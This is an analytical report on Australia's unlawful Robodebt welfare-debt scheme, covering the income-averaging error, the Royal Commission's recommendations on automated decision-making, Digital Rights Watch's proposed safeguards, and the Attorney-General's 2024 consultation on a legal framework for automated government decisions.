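# Digital Rights Watch, Robodebt and automated government decisions in Australia

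## How Robodebt worked and what the Royal Commission recommended on automation

Digital Rights Watch, an Australian charity founded in 2016, campaigns for privacy and other rights online. It has cited Robodebt, the Australian government's unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts automatically, as evidence that agencies need legal limits on automated decisions.

Automated decision-making, or ADM, is the use of a computer program to make an administrative decision or do part of the work of making one. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, includes programs that make the final decision, recommend one to an official or only gather some of the facts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, uses a narrower definition that excludes software that merely helps a human decision-maker. He classes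 Robodebt as ADM but admits that this stretches the definition, since the government had mostly automated an existing process and withdrawn the people who used to investigate.

### From data match to debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink, the payments agency, then part of the Department of Human Services. Employers reported the same earnings to the Australian Taxation Office, but as a total for a period of employment, and they could give that period as just the financial year.

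Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Staff chose about 20,000 files a year, checked each one and contacted the person. If the difference remained, they required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined what replaced this process. Holmes described it in the overview of her report, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

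The system matched the records and sent a letter to anyone whose figures differed, telling them to go online and explain. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter so that people would use the website. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from jobs held up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some people had moved and never saw the letter. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's total, which was often correct, without being warned that their answer would lead to a debt.

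If the person did not reply, agreed with the total or could not explain the difference, the system applied income averaging. It divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the reported period and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. If that income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, and could add a 10 per cent penalty. It then deducted money from current recipients' payments or demanded instalments from former recipients. People who did not respond could lose their tax refunds and be contacted by debt collectors, who worked on commission, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

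An invented and simplified example shows the error. A person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. The employer reports $26,000 for the full year, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. Suppose that benefits fall by 60 cents for each dollar of income above $150. For each fortnight on benefits the system finds an overpayment of:

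0.60 × ($1,000 − $150) = $510

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $6,630, and the penalty would add $663. The true debt is zero, because the person earned nothing while on benefits. If the employer had reported the dates of the job, the same calculation would have assigned $2,000 to each working fortnight and nothing to the rest, and would have shown no debt. Averaging is reliable only when a person's pay was steady across the reported period. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it worked badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

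### Dates, people and money

Human Services ran pilots from May 2015 and began a manual version of the scheme that July. It launched the online system in July 2016 and sent 20,000 notices a week from September. The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data, and it closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

Estimates of the scheme's reach vary because they count different things. The main estimates come from Carney, the Royal Commission, *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). All sums are in Australian dollars.

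| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,149,190 | Reviews under the three online versions of the scheme, added together | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| More than 1 million | Current and former recipients who received letters | Clarke and colleagues |
| 526,000 | People against whom the government raised debts, 794,000 debts in all | Carney |
| 433,000 | People against whom the government raised debts, on a lower count | Clarke and colleagues |
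| 381,000 | People who received refunds, worth $746 million in all | Overview in the Tasmanian Times |
| $1.751 billion | Debts that the government had to repay or write off | Carney |

The last figure is the best measure of what the government unlawfully claimed. Some of the people it covers had been overpaid, as Holmes acknowledged, but averaging could not establish who they were or what they owed.

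Recipients began a class action on the day the government abandoned averaging, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day set for trial. The settlement is commonly valued at $1.8 billion. Most of that is refunds and cancelled debts, which the government had already promised in May 2020, and only a small part is compensation. An appeal over whether the compensation was adequate led to a second settlement in September 2025, in which the government offered a further $475 million. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the full cost of the second settlement at $548.5 million and the combined total at $2.4 billion.

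The scheme also cost more than it saved. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Royal Commission estimated actual savings of about $406 million, against about $971 million spent on running the scheme and winding it back, for a net cost of about $565 million.

### Why averaging was unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 tied entitlement to a person's actual income in each fortnight. It allowed averaging in a few defined circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials had occasionally used averaging, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the person's pay was regular. The new scheme treated the average alone as sufficient proof. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the department was claiming debts that it had no evidence for. The penalty also depended on the person having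 failed to report a change in income, which nobody had established.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* notes that section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has, since 2001, let the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Robodebt's use of a computer was therefore not the legal problem. A decision made by a program under that section still requires evidence that would justify the same decision by an official.

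The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, reached this view of averaging in September 2019. Two months later, in Deanna Amato's case, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

### What officials and ministers knew

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also had evidence from the same year that just over 95 per cent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand.

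The legal warning reached ministers in February 2015, in a brief stating that the proposal would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it. Within two weeks, officials had prepared a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The version that went to ministers the same month stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that some senior officials knew this would mislead Cabinet, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed.

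Later warnings came from several sources. About 60 per cent of people in the 2015 pilot did not respond to the department, so officials could have predicted that averaging would become routine. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the process could not gather the information a proper investigation needed. The Australian Council of Social Service, the peak body for community services, wrote to the minister that December about inaccurate debts. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Social Services did not have the advice finalised, and Human Services kept raising debts for more than a year.

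Holmes found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. According to government figures, about four in five of the online reviews came after that.

### The part the software played

The software introduced further faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The department had not tested the screens with users. Automation also removed the official who might have noticed that a debt made no sense, and it let the department send as many notices in a week as it had once carried out investigations in a year. Holmes concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm".

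Staff could apply the unlawful rule without software. In the manual program of 2015, they raised debts from the same tax data when people did not reply. In 2017 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, had a manual step added before the system could average anyone's income, but averaging continued. Between 2017–18 and 2019–20, the department used it in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations. The human step made little difference to legality because the person carrying it out had to apply the same rule.

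The officials who designed the scheme and the ministers who defended it were responsible for that rule. The Royal Commission described a public service under heavy pressure to find savings, where staff were reluctant to pass on bad news.

### Why existing review and watchdogs did not stop it

People with a Robodebt already had a right to review by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine a decision and set it aside. Using that right took confidence and some understanding of what had happened, but the debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

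Some people still won their cases at the tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and directed the Department of Human Services to recalculate using actual fortnightly pay records. The department did not appeal. It complied with such rulings in individual cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients, and often other tribunal members, could not know about them.

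The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false claim that Human Services had since changed the process to address its concerns. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality, and his April 2017 report accepted that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers cited that report for years. When his office examined the scheme again in 2019, it removed a section on legality after pressure from the head of Human Services.

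Holmes also criticised the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information, and the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees how agencies handle legal work. The coordination office asked Human Services about the scheme in January 2017 but could not compel a report, and it dropped the matter after a conversation that nobody recorded.

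The courts eventually ended the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in February 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Amato's case followed in June. Carney concludes that an equally inaccurate but lawful scheme would probably have survived under the old arrangements until a change of government.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission found in its chapter on automation that Parliament had authorised automated decision-making one statute at a time, without general standards for which decisions agencies should automate or how people could challenge them. It made two recommendations in response.

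In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider legislation creating a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said agencies that use automated decision-making should give the people affected a clear path to review, disclose the automation on their websites and explain in plain language how it works, and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny.

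In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission said the government should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine the technical aspects of these decisions and their effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

The second recommendation addresses a weakness in the first. Robodebt's victims could seek review, but Holmes wrote that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of that size. Publishing the rules would have exposed the averaging step earlier, but the press and welfare groups had exposed it by January 2017 and ministers continued the scheme anyway. An auditor could examine a whole system without waiting for someone to appeal. But recommendation 17.2 does not list legality among the auditor's subjects or propose a power to halt a system.

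Holmes also made recommendations about the checks that had failed. She wanted the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-level welfare decisions, and she proposed a law requiring agencies to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

### The government's response

In November 2023 the government announced that it had accepted, outright or in principle, all 56 recommendations, although the Royal Commission's own list has 57. The last item, which is unnumbered, calls for the repeal of section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which keeps Cabinet documents confidential. The government classed this item as a "closing observation", so it could claim to have accepted every recommendation while rejecting a change Holmes had asked for. It argued that ministers need to speak frankly in private. The label had some basis, since the item came from the report's closing observations.

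The government accepted both recommendations on automation without qualification, but Holmes had asked it only to "consider" reform, so this committed it to little. On recommendation 17.1, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet said the government would consider opportunities for legislation, including review pathways and enough transparency for independent scrutiny. It did not repeat the specific call to make business rules and algorithms available. On 17.2, the government promised appropriate oversight and agreed to consider a monitoring body. The introduction to the same document went further and described a commitment to develop "a comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for ADM. The Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation on that framework a year later, in November 2024.

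## The safeguards Digital Rights Watch proposed, 2022 to 2024

Digital Rights Watch asked for legal limits on automated decisions more than a year before the Royal Commission reported. In April 2022, the federal Digital Technology Taskforce was seeking views on how Australia should regulate AI and automated decision-making. In its *Submission to the Digital Technology Taskforce* (2022), Digital Rights Watch complained that the taskforce had concentrated on removing barriers to economic growth and neglected the people these systems affect. It cited Robodebt as an example of the harm that follows when governments use algorithms "without appropriate rules, risk assessments and safeguards".

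That describes Robodebt only in part. The Social Security Act already contained the relevant rule, and the department broke it. A new safeguard would have helped only if it had exposed the breach sooner or stopped the department from repeating it.

### Three rights and an impact assessment

The organisation wanted people to have three rights when government agencies use AI or ADM:

- a right to object to automated decision-making and opt out of it
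- a right to seek review of, and appeal against, any decision that a computer made "wholly or partly"
- a right to an accessible, plain-language explanation of how the system works, how it reached a decision, or both

It cited similar rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The words "wholly or partly" matter for Robodebt because, if the right had covered only fully automated decisions, the department could have argued that the manual step added in 2017 meant an official had made the decision.

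Digital Rights Watch also proposed requiring organisations that plan to use AI or ADM in high-risk areas to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented check of a system's legality, risks and likely effects before anyone uses it. These organisations would also have to audit and evaluate the system. Digital Rights Watch listed five factors for deciding what counts as high risk, adapted from a guide by the consultancy Salinger Privacy.

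| Factor | Does it fit Robodebt? |
|---|---|
| The system operates in a critical sector, such as welfare, health or law enforcement | Yes |
| It may have a critical effect on people's health, opportunities, finances or legal position | Yes: it led to debts, penalties and lost tax refunds |
| It makes decisions, predictions or recommendations on a large scale | Yes: it sent 20,000 notices a week |
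| It uses attributes protected by discrimination law, or information that privacy law classes as sensitive | Doubtful: it ran on earnings and tax records |
| Its decisions or predictions will adversely affect vulnerable or marginalised groups | Yes: it pursued current and former welfare recipients |

The organisation did not say how many of these factors a system must meet, but Robodebt would have qualified under almost any threshold.

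### The submission of July 2023

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a broader consultation on "safe and responsible AI" on 1 June 2023. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023), dated 26 July, kept the three rights but extended them to cover companies as well as government agencies. It also strengthened the right to an explanation, so that people would learn how the system works, how it reached the decision and what personal information it used.

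The organisation also asked for a federal Human Rights Act and an AI law in line with the EU's AI Act, including a category of prohibited uses. It dropped the recommendation for an impact assessment, although it still wanted organisations to revisit their risk assessments as systems change. Its recommended risk factors no longer included scale, though it warned elsewhere in the paper that AI can do harm at "immense speed and scale".

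Digital Rights Watch filed this submission 19 days after the Royal Commission reported, but did not mention Robodebt in it. The paper repeats the 2022 passage about people losing access to government support almost word for word, but omits the sentence on Robodebt that followed it. It keeps an American example, the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending. The organisation gave no reason for the change. It may have drafted much of the paper before the Commission reported, since the consultation had been open for five weeks by then. In *Submission*, the web post that published the paper on 14 August, Floreani (2023) described it as an early contribution that the organisation planned to develop later.

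The omission weakened the paper. The Royal Commission had just recommended a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of automated decisions, which are close to two of the three rights Digital Rights Watch proposed. The organisation could have cited the Commission's findings in support of both.

### Later statements on Robodebt

Digital Rights Watch discussed Robodebt again in May 2024, during a Senate inquiry into AI. Its *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) discussed *Automating Inequality*, in which the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how agencies collect data on poor people and then use it against them. Digital Rights Watch called Robodebt "the obvious example of this in Australia" and said that preventing another such program should be a key objective of AI regulation. It referred to the scheme's "well-documented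 harms" without naming the Royal Commission.

Digital Rights Watch repeated the three rights as it had worded them in 2023 and made two stronger proposals. The first was a new regulator that could demand information, supervise AI systems, impose fines and stop the use of systems that had produced unfair outcomes. The second was a right to redress and a ban on unfair treatment by an AI system. Redress could include compensation, or a standard sum for people who could not easily prove a financial loss.

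Later that year, when the Treasury was reviewing consumer law, Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Treasury* (2024) contained little about automated government decisions. The organisation suggested easing the burden of proof on consumers harmed by AI products, because they cannot see how the products work. Robodebt recipients had the same difficulty and still had to disprove their debts, but the organisation did not extend the idea to them.

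Digital Rights Watch attached an earlier submission, from October 2024, on the government's proposed guardrails for high-risk AI. It had argued there that the definition of AI should include simpler automated decision-making systems, because they can produce similar outcomes. Without that change, an AI law might not have covered Robodebt. Carney quotes a Senate committee's definition of AI as a system that generates its outputs "without explicit programming", whereas the department had programmed its system to divide an annual total by the number of fortnights. In the October 2024 submission, Digital Rights Watch also called for an early assessment of whether certain tools should exist, even if they comply with the guardrails.

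Gledhill-Tucker (2025) wrote about Robodebt at greater length in *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI*, an article for the organisation's website. The article gives the increase in interventions from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. These figures also appear in the Royal Commission's report, but the article does not name the Commission either.

### Little on human oversight

The submissions contain very little about human oversight, in which a named official can check, override and answer for an automated result. In 2022 Digital Rights Watch noted that the GDPR gives people a right to review by a human decision-maker, but its own recommendation asked only for "review", which an agency could arguably provide with a second automated check. Opting out implies that a person would take over the case, but the organisation did not say what that person should be able to do.

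UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre, was more specific. It argued in a joint submission to the Royal Commission that Robodebt recipients had "no effective access to human arbiters", and recommended that a person make the final decision in some partly automated systems. Gledhill-Tucker made a similar argument for Digital Rights Watch in 2025, that some systems need a human in the loop to ensure fairness and take responsibility when things go wrong.

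Having a human in the loop would not have been enough for Robodebt, because officials also averaged people's income by hand. That person would have needed the authority to refuse to apply the rule.

### What the three rights would have done about a false debt

In the earlier example, averaging produced a debt of $6,630 for a worker whose true debt was zero.

A right to opt out would have helped this person only if they had received the letter and known that a computer was assessing them. Their file would then have gone to an official, who might have asked the employer for pay records and found no debt. But the official might also have averaged the same tax data, as staff did in the manual program of 2015. Everyone who didn't opt out would have stayed in the automated system. The right could have had a wider effect if very many people had used it, because the department had previously investigated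 only about 20,000 files a year and could not have handled a large number of objections by hand.

The right to an explanation would have been more useful, especially as the organisation worded it in 2023. A general account of the system might have told the worker only that the department compared their declared income with tax records. An account of the decision and the data behind it would have shown that the department had divided $26,000 by 26 and assumed they earned $1,000 even in fortnights when they had no job. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters gave no such explanation, which was one reason people could not easily challenge their debts. Carney notes that the details remained unclear even to the experienced barrister and legal aid solicitors who brought the Federal Court cases.

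With an explanation in the first letter, the worker could have objected before the department raised the debt, but Digital Rights Watch did not specify when the explanation should come. Even if an explanation had shown people that the figure was wrong, they would still have had to disprove it, and some had thrown away their old payslips.

The worker already had a right to review. A tribunal that insisted on actual pay records would have reduced the debt to zero, but only for that person and only after the department had raised it. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached external review, or roughly 400 of the 794,000. People first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the department had imposed without a basis in legislation. The department also delayed or avoided making the formal decision people needed before they could go to the tribunal. A right to appeal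 "a decision" does not solve that problem unless the law also stops agencies from withholding decisions.

### What the broader proposals would have done

An impact assessment could have protected everyone, because it would have taken place before the first debt letter was sent. The government already had the evidence it needed in the 2014 legal warning and the comparison of averaged debts with those that staff calculated by hand, and a competent assessor would have found both.

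However, officials who knew about the legal problem still prepared a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, and they could have produced an equally misleading impact assessment. Digital Rights Watch left the assessment to the organisation that wanted to use the system. It did not say whether anyone independent should check the result, whether the public could read it or whether a bad result would block the system, though each of those details would have mattered more than the assessment itself.

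In 2023, Digital Rights Watch wanted an AI law that would cover how an agency uses a system as well as the technology itself. It compared this to the rules for cars, which include safety standards for the vehicle and speed limits for the driver. The distinction applies well to Robodebt, because dividing an annual income by 26 is harmless until an agency treats the answer as proof of a debt.

A Human Rights Act would have been less certain to help. Digital Rights Watch proposed it partly to make Parliament consider human rights when passing new laws on AI. That check would not have applied to Robodebt, because officials told Cabinet that the scheme needed no legislation. The Act might have given recipients another argument in court, but nobody brought a Federal Court case until 2019.

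The organisation has relied most consistently on privacy law. Gledhill-Tucker argues that the government reused information people had supplied for their tax returns to assess their welfare payments, and hopes that limits on collection and a "fair and reasonable" test would make such systems impossible. A strict ban on reuse would have stopped the scheme before any letter went out, but it would also have ended the older process, in which staff treated the same data match only as a reason to investigate. The fair and reasonable test suits the problem better because it takes account of the risk of harm and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate, so a regulator could have used it to allow the matching but forbid the averaging.

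### Carney's objection to individual rights

Carney argues that rights of this kind leave the causes of the harm in place. He is criticising the government's reforms, not Digital Rights Watch, but his argument also applies to the three rights.

Part of the argument is that an automated system can produce thousands of wrong decisions in a week, while very few people seek review. Even successful appeals may change nothing for others. About 210 first-level tribunal rulings went against Robodebt. The government appealed none of them, which kept the issue out of the tribunal's second level, where hearings are public.

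Carney accepts that the law has improved since then. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can publish important welfare rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The first problem it referred to the council concerned software that had assigned earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. In March 2025 the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

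The other part of the argument is that a right to appeal does not reduce the pressure to save money that leads governments to build these systems. Most Australian welfare proposals begin when a Cabinet committee demands savings. Drawing on the researcher Jacob Priergaard, Carney explains that the department delivering payments could not change welfare policy, because another department controlled it. It could save money only by making its services cheaper or by pursuing recipients more aggressively, and Robodebt was expected to do both.

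He is also sceptical of safeguards that apply before launch. Governments keep large savings measures confidential until they announce them, so outsiders can comment only after ministers have counted the savings. He suggests starting such schemes as trials that officials can change in response to users, with the Department of Finance accepting in advance that the savings may shrink.

### The reply in the organisation's own proposals

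Digital Rights Watch had already conceded much of this in May 2024, when it said it was "unrealistic" to rely on individuals to bring claims when they may not know about the harm or be able to trace it to a particular agency. It proposed a regulator for this reason. Carney also wants a body with enforcement powers to oversee automated decision-making in welfare.

Such a regulator could have acted on Robodebt without waiting for the worker with the $6,630 debt to complain. In January 2017, when the averaging was public knowledge and most of the online reviews had not yet happened, it could have demanded the calculation rules and the legal advice, then ordered the department to stop. The proposal goes further than the Royal Commission's recommendation 17.2, which does not mention a power to halt a system. The ban on unfair treatment would also cover a scheme that was lawful but inaccurate,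 the case that worries Carney most.

Carney also opposes matching safeguards to levels of risk in welfare, because errors that look harmless individually can add up to serious losses. Digital Rights Watch's 2022 list meets this objection because it counts the welfare sector itself as a sign of high risk, whatever the size of each error.

The reply is weaker on the government's motives. A regulator needs honest information and a willingness to use its powers, and the Ombudsman had accepted a false assurance from Social Services in 2017. Nothing in the submissions would change how Cabinet sets savings targets. The right to redress comes closest to addressing motives, because it would make unfair treatment expensive. If the standard sum were $1,000, paying it to all 526,000 people with Robodebts would have cost $526 million, about a ninth of the savings the government had budgeted for. That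 cost would have deterred officials only if they had expected the government to have to pay it.

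## The Attorney-General's consultation on a framework for automated decisions

The Attorney-General's Department took responses to its consultation paper from 13 November 2024 until 15 January 2025. Before writing the paper, the department reviewed federal legislation and found 46 instances of laws that authorised automated decision-making. Some only gave an agency permission to automate, while others added safeguards. The department wanted a single framework to make these laws consistent, as recommendation 17.1 had suggested.

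The consultation had nine questions. Two were about which transparency rules should apply and how to balance them against the need to protect sensitive information. Four were about what safeguards there should be before a system is launched, across the whole system, for individual decisions, and after a decision. The other three were about whether and when to notify people, which exemptions to allow, and whether safeguards should vary with risk.

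Digital Rights Watch has no known submission to this consultation, so only its earlier documents indicate how it might have answered. They are most relevant to six of the questions.

| What the department asked about | Digital Rights Watch's earlier position |
|---|---|
| Transparency rules | A plain-language explanation of the system or the decision (2022), later both, with the personal information used (2023) |
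| Safeguards before launch | An algorithmic impact assessment in high-risk areas (2022) |
| Safeguards for a whole system | Audit and evaluation (2022), and a regulator that could stop a system's use (May 2024) |
| Safeguards for individual decisions | A right to object and opt out (2022 onwards) |
| Safeguards after a decision | A right to review and appeal (2022 onwards), and to redress (May 2024) |
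| Variation with risk | Five factors for identifying high-risk systems (2022) |

### Which automated steps the framework would cover

The department defined ADM as the use of technology to automate a decision-making process. ADM can include AI, but most federal systems follow simple fixed rules. One of the department's examples was a program that reads an applicant's age from identity documents and approves a payment if the person is over 18. A machine-learning system might instead use past decisions to infer whether a new application has a charitable purpose.

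The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, asked for explicit distinctions between automated decision-making (ADM) and AI in its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025). The distinction would help in a case like Robodebt, because a law on ADM would clearly apply to a program that only divides annual income by 26. It would be a problem if the government applied its strictest rules only to AI. Digital Rights Watch had wanted those rules to cover simple automated systems too.

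The department also had to choose how much of a process to regulate. Since a High Court ruling in 1990, Australian courts have generally treated a "decision" as the final step that settles a matter, and conclusions reached along the way do not usually count. "Administrative action" is wider and includes using a power, performing a duty or failing to do either. The department thought the wider term would cover most government conduct that affects people, but would impose costs on agencies for actions that have no direct effect on anyone's rights.

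In Robodebt, the decision was to raise a debt. Matching the records, sending the letter and averaging the income were steps towards it, so a framework limited to final decisions could have missed the step that caused the error. The department acknowledged this risk in general terms, suggesting that an automated step might need the same safeguards as a final decision if it affected the outcome significantly enough. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney also discussed the meaning of a reviewable "decision" in its *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025).

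### Transparency

The department set out three kinds of disclosure. Agencies could publish general information about their use of ADM, report statistics on it, or release their business rules and algorithms.

As an example of giving the public general information, it cited a 2024 law on a register of text-message senders. Under that law, the head of the communications regulator must announce on the regulator's website that it has arranged to use automated decision-making and identify the legal provisions involved. Welfare recipients would have learned from a notice like this that a computer was making decisions under the Social Security Act, but not that it was averaging their income.

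The Attorney-General's Department saw several difficulties with publishing the business rules behind automated decisions. Fraudsters could tailor their claims to the rules, hackers could learn about weak points, and companies that supply software could lose trade secrets. Most people cannot read code, and some AI systems have no fixed rules to publish. The department suggested that agencies could instead publish the principles behind an algorithm, or case studies of how it works.

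The fraud argument is much stronger for some rules than for others. If an agency sends letters only when a mismatch exceeds a certain amount, publishing that amount helps people stay just below it. Disclosing that the agency averages annual income helps honest claimants object and is of very little use to dishonest ones. An agency could therefore publish how it calculates a debt and show its fraud checks only to an independent expert. The ADM+S Centre, a national research centre on automated decisions, says its submission also favoured transparency with qualifications.

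Freedom of information law already requires most agencies to publish material they use to make decisions that affect the public. It exempts trade secrets, and it protects some information about an agency's operations unless disclosure would be in the public interest. The department considered similar exemptions in the new framework, and they could apply to safeguards as well as transparency. It did not say who would decide whether an agency qualified for an exemption. If agencies decided for themselves, those with something to hide would have the most reason to claim one.

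### Checks before and during use

An agency might have to assess a system's risks, including whether it complied with the law, before launching it. To avoid duplication, the department suggested building this into the risk assessments agencies already carry out.

In its submission to the Attorney-General's Department, the Australian Human Rights Commission called for mandatory human rights impact assessments before agencies deploy automated decision-making. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network recommended risk assessments that draw on models under the GDPR.

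The usefulness of an assessment depends on which risks it considers. The Attorney-General's Department described biased data as a major risk of ADM, but it also said that a well-designed system could reduce human bias. Digital Rights Watch had objected to a similar claim in its *Submission to the Digital Technology Taskforce on the Issues Paper* (2022), warning against the belief that "data doesn't lie" because historical records can carry old prejudices into new decisions. Robodebt shows a different problem. The employers' totals were often correct, but the government drew a false conclusion from them, so an assessor who checked only the quality of the data could have approved the scheme.

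One of the department's less prominent options would have dealt with this directly. It would have required an identifiable person, the one who authorises or controls a system, to take reasonable steps to ensure that the system's decisions rest on information "on which an officer could have made that decision". No officer could lawfully have raised a debt on averaged tax data alone, so Robodebt would have failed this test from the start.

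The department offered a weaker alternative, under which that person would only have to be "satisfied" that the system would be programmed to comply with administrative law. Officials who were willing to tell Cabinet that Robodebt needed no legislation could also have said they were satisfied that it would comply.

Once a system was running, the agency might have to keep good records, update the software when the law changed and arrange regular internal and external audits. Audits could have helped with Robodebt, but updates would not have, because its central rule was wrong from the beginning. The department wanted audits to check that a system reflects "the relevant law and policy", whereas the Royal Commission had not listed legality among the subjects for its proposed auditor. But law and policy can conflict, as they did in Robodebt, so an auditor would need clear instructions to put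 the law first.

### Enforcement

Much of this was already official advice. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council published principles for automated decisions, including one that systems must comply with administrative law. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt fell short of that principle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to ADM also recommends risk assessments, audits and regular updates. Turning this advice into law would make it binding, but under Robodebt the government broke the Social Security Act for years.

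In its *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), the ADM+S Centre argued mainly that the department's focus on legislation and regulation overlooked enforcement and accountability. The criticism is fair, because the department did not propose a penalty for an agency that skipped a risk assessment or ignored an audit. The glossary of its consultation paper lists the Regulatory Powers Act, which contains standard powers to investigate and penalise breaches of federal law, but the paper never discusses how to use them.

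The nine questions also didn't cover the monitoring body in recommendation 17.2. The department said only that its work on the framework would inform the government's thinking about such a body. The ADM+S Centre recommended an independent oversight body anyway.

The order in which the government approached these reforms matters because some safeguards depend on someone enforcing them. A duty to take reasonable steps would have exposed Robodebt's illegality only if someone outside the two departments could have found out what those steps were.

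### Notice, reasons and review rights

People cannot challenge an automated decision if they do not know about it. The department considered requiring agencies to notify people in writing, either beforehand or along with the decision, but worried that too many notices about routine matters would lead people to ignore them all. The Human Rights Commission wanted agencies to tell people when automated decision-making is used.

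The department suggested that applicants could sign a declaration, before they applied, acknowledging that a computer would assess them. This would tell them about the automation, but none of the department's options included an equivalent of the right to opt out that Digital Rights Watch proposed. A declaration would also have been of little use to people caught up in Robodebt, who were pursued for benefits they had received years earlier and needed to learn about the automation in the first letter.

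The department was cautious about a new right to reasons because it might duplicate existing rights. People can already ask for reasons if they are entitled to challenge a decision at the Administrative Review Tribunal or under the main federal law on judicial review. However, these rights apply only if the person asks and the agency has made a decision that is open to challenge, so they do not guarantee that the agency's first letter will come with an explanation.

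For merits review, in which a reviewer reconsiders the whole decision, the department outlined three possible rules:

- people could seek both internal and external review of every automated decision
- people could seek external review of every automated decision
- people could seek external review only if they could have done so had a human made the decision

None of these would have given Robodebt recipients anything new, because they already had both kinds of review. The first two would help people in areas where Parliament has not provided for external review. They would also give agencies an incentive to have an official approve each result, because a manual decision would carry fewer review rights than an automated one. To prevent this, the law would have to cover partly automated decisions, as Digital Rights Watch's phrase "wholly or partly" would do.

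ACCAN wanted people to have routes to escalation, merits review or redress, depending on their circumstances, but the department's options did not include compensation.

The department accepted that review by tribunals and courts is not enough on its own, acknowledging that Robodebt had caused considerable harm before they could stop it. It drew on the legal scholars Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray, who argue for safeguards at every stage of automation. The department said this approach could divide the work of finding and fixing errors more fairly between agencies and the people affected. Yet none of its nine consultation questions was about who should have to prove that a debt exists, and a better right to appeal would not necessarily lift that burden from recipients.

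### Human oversight

The Royal Commission considered human intervention one of the most effective protections against the failure of automated systems. The department suggested several ways to provide it.

A program could refer a case to an official when the facts did not fit its rules. This would have sent few Robodebts to an official, because Robodebt's program had a rule for almost everyone, including people who did not reply.

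For especially sensitive decisions, a program could be allowed to decide only in a person's favour, with officials making all other decisions. Under this rule, every proposed debt would have gone to an official. The department objected that this would add cost and delay without benefit where the law leaves no discretion and an official would reach the same outcome. That is true only if the facts are right, and in Robodebt they were often wrong. An official could have corrected them by asking the employer.

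Even so, human involvement guarantees very little. In his submission to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, warned that a "human in the loop" may simply approve the machine's output. The department's own examples of partial automation included a computer that recommends a decision and an official who accepts it without significant analysis. The department also warned that officials can lose their skills and come to rely on the system.

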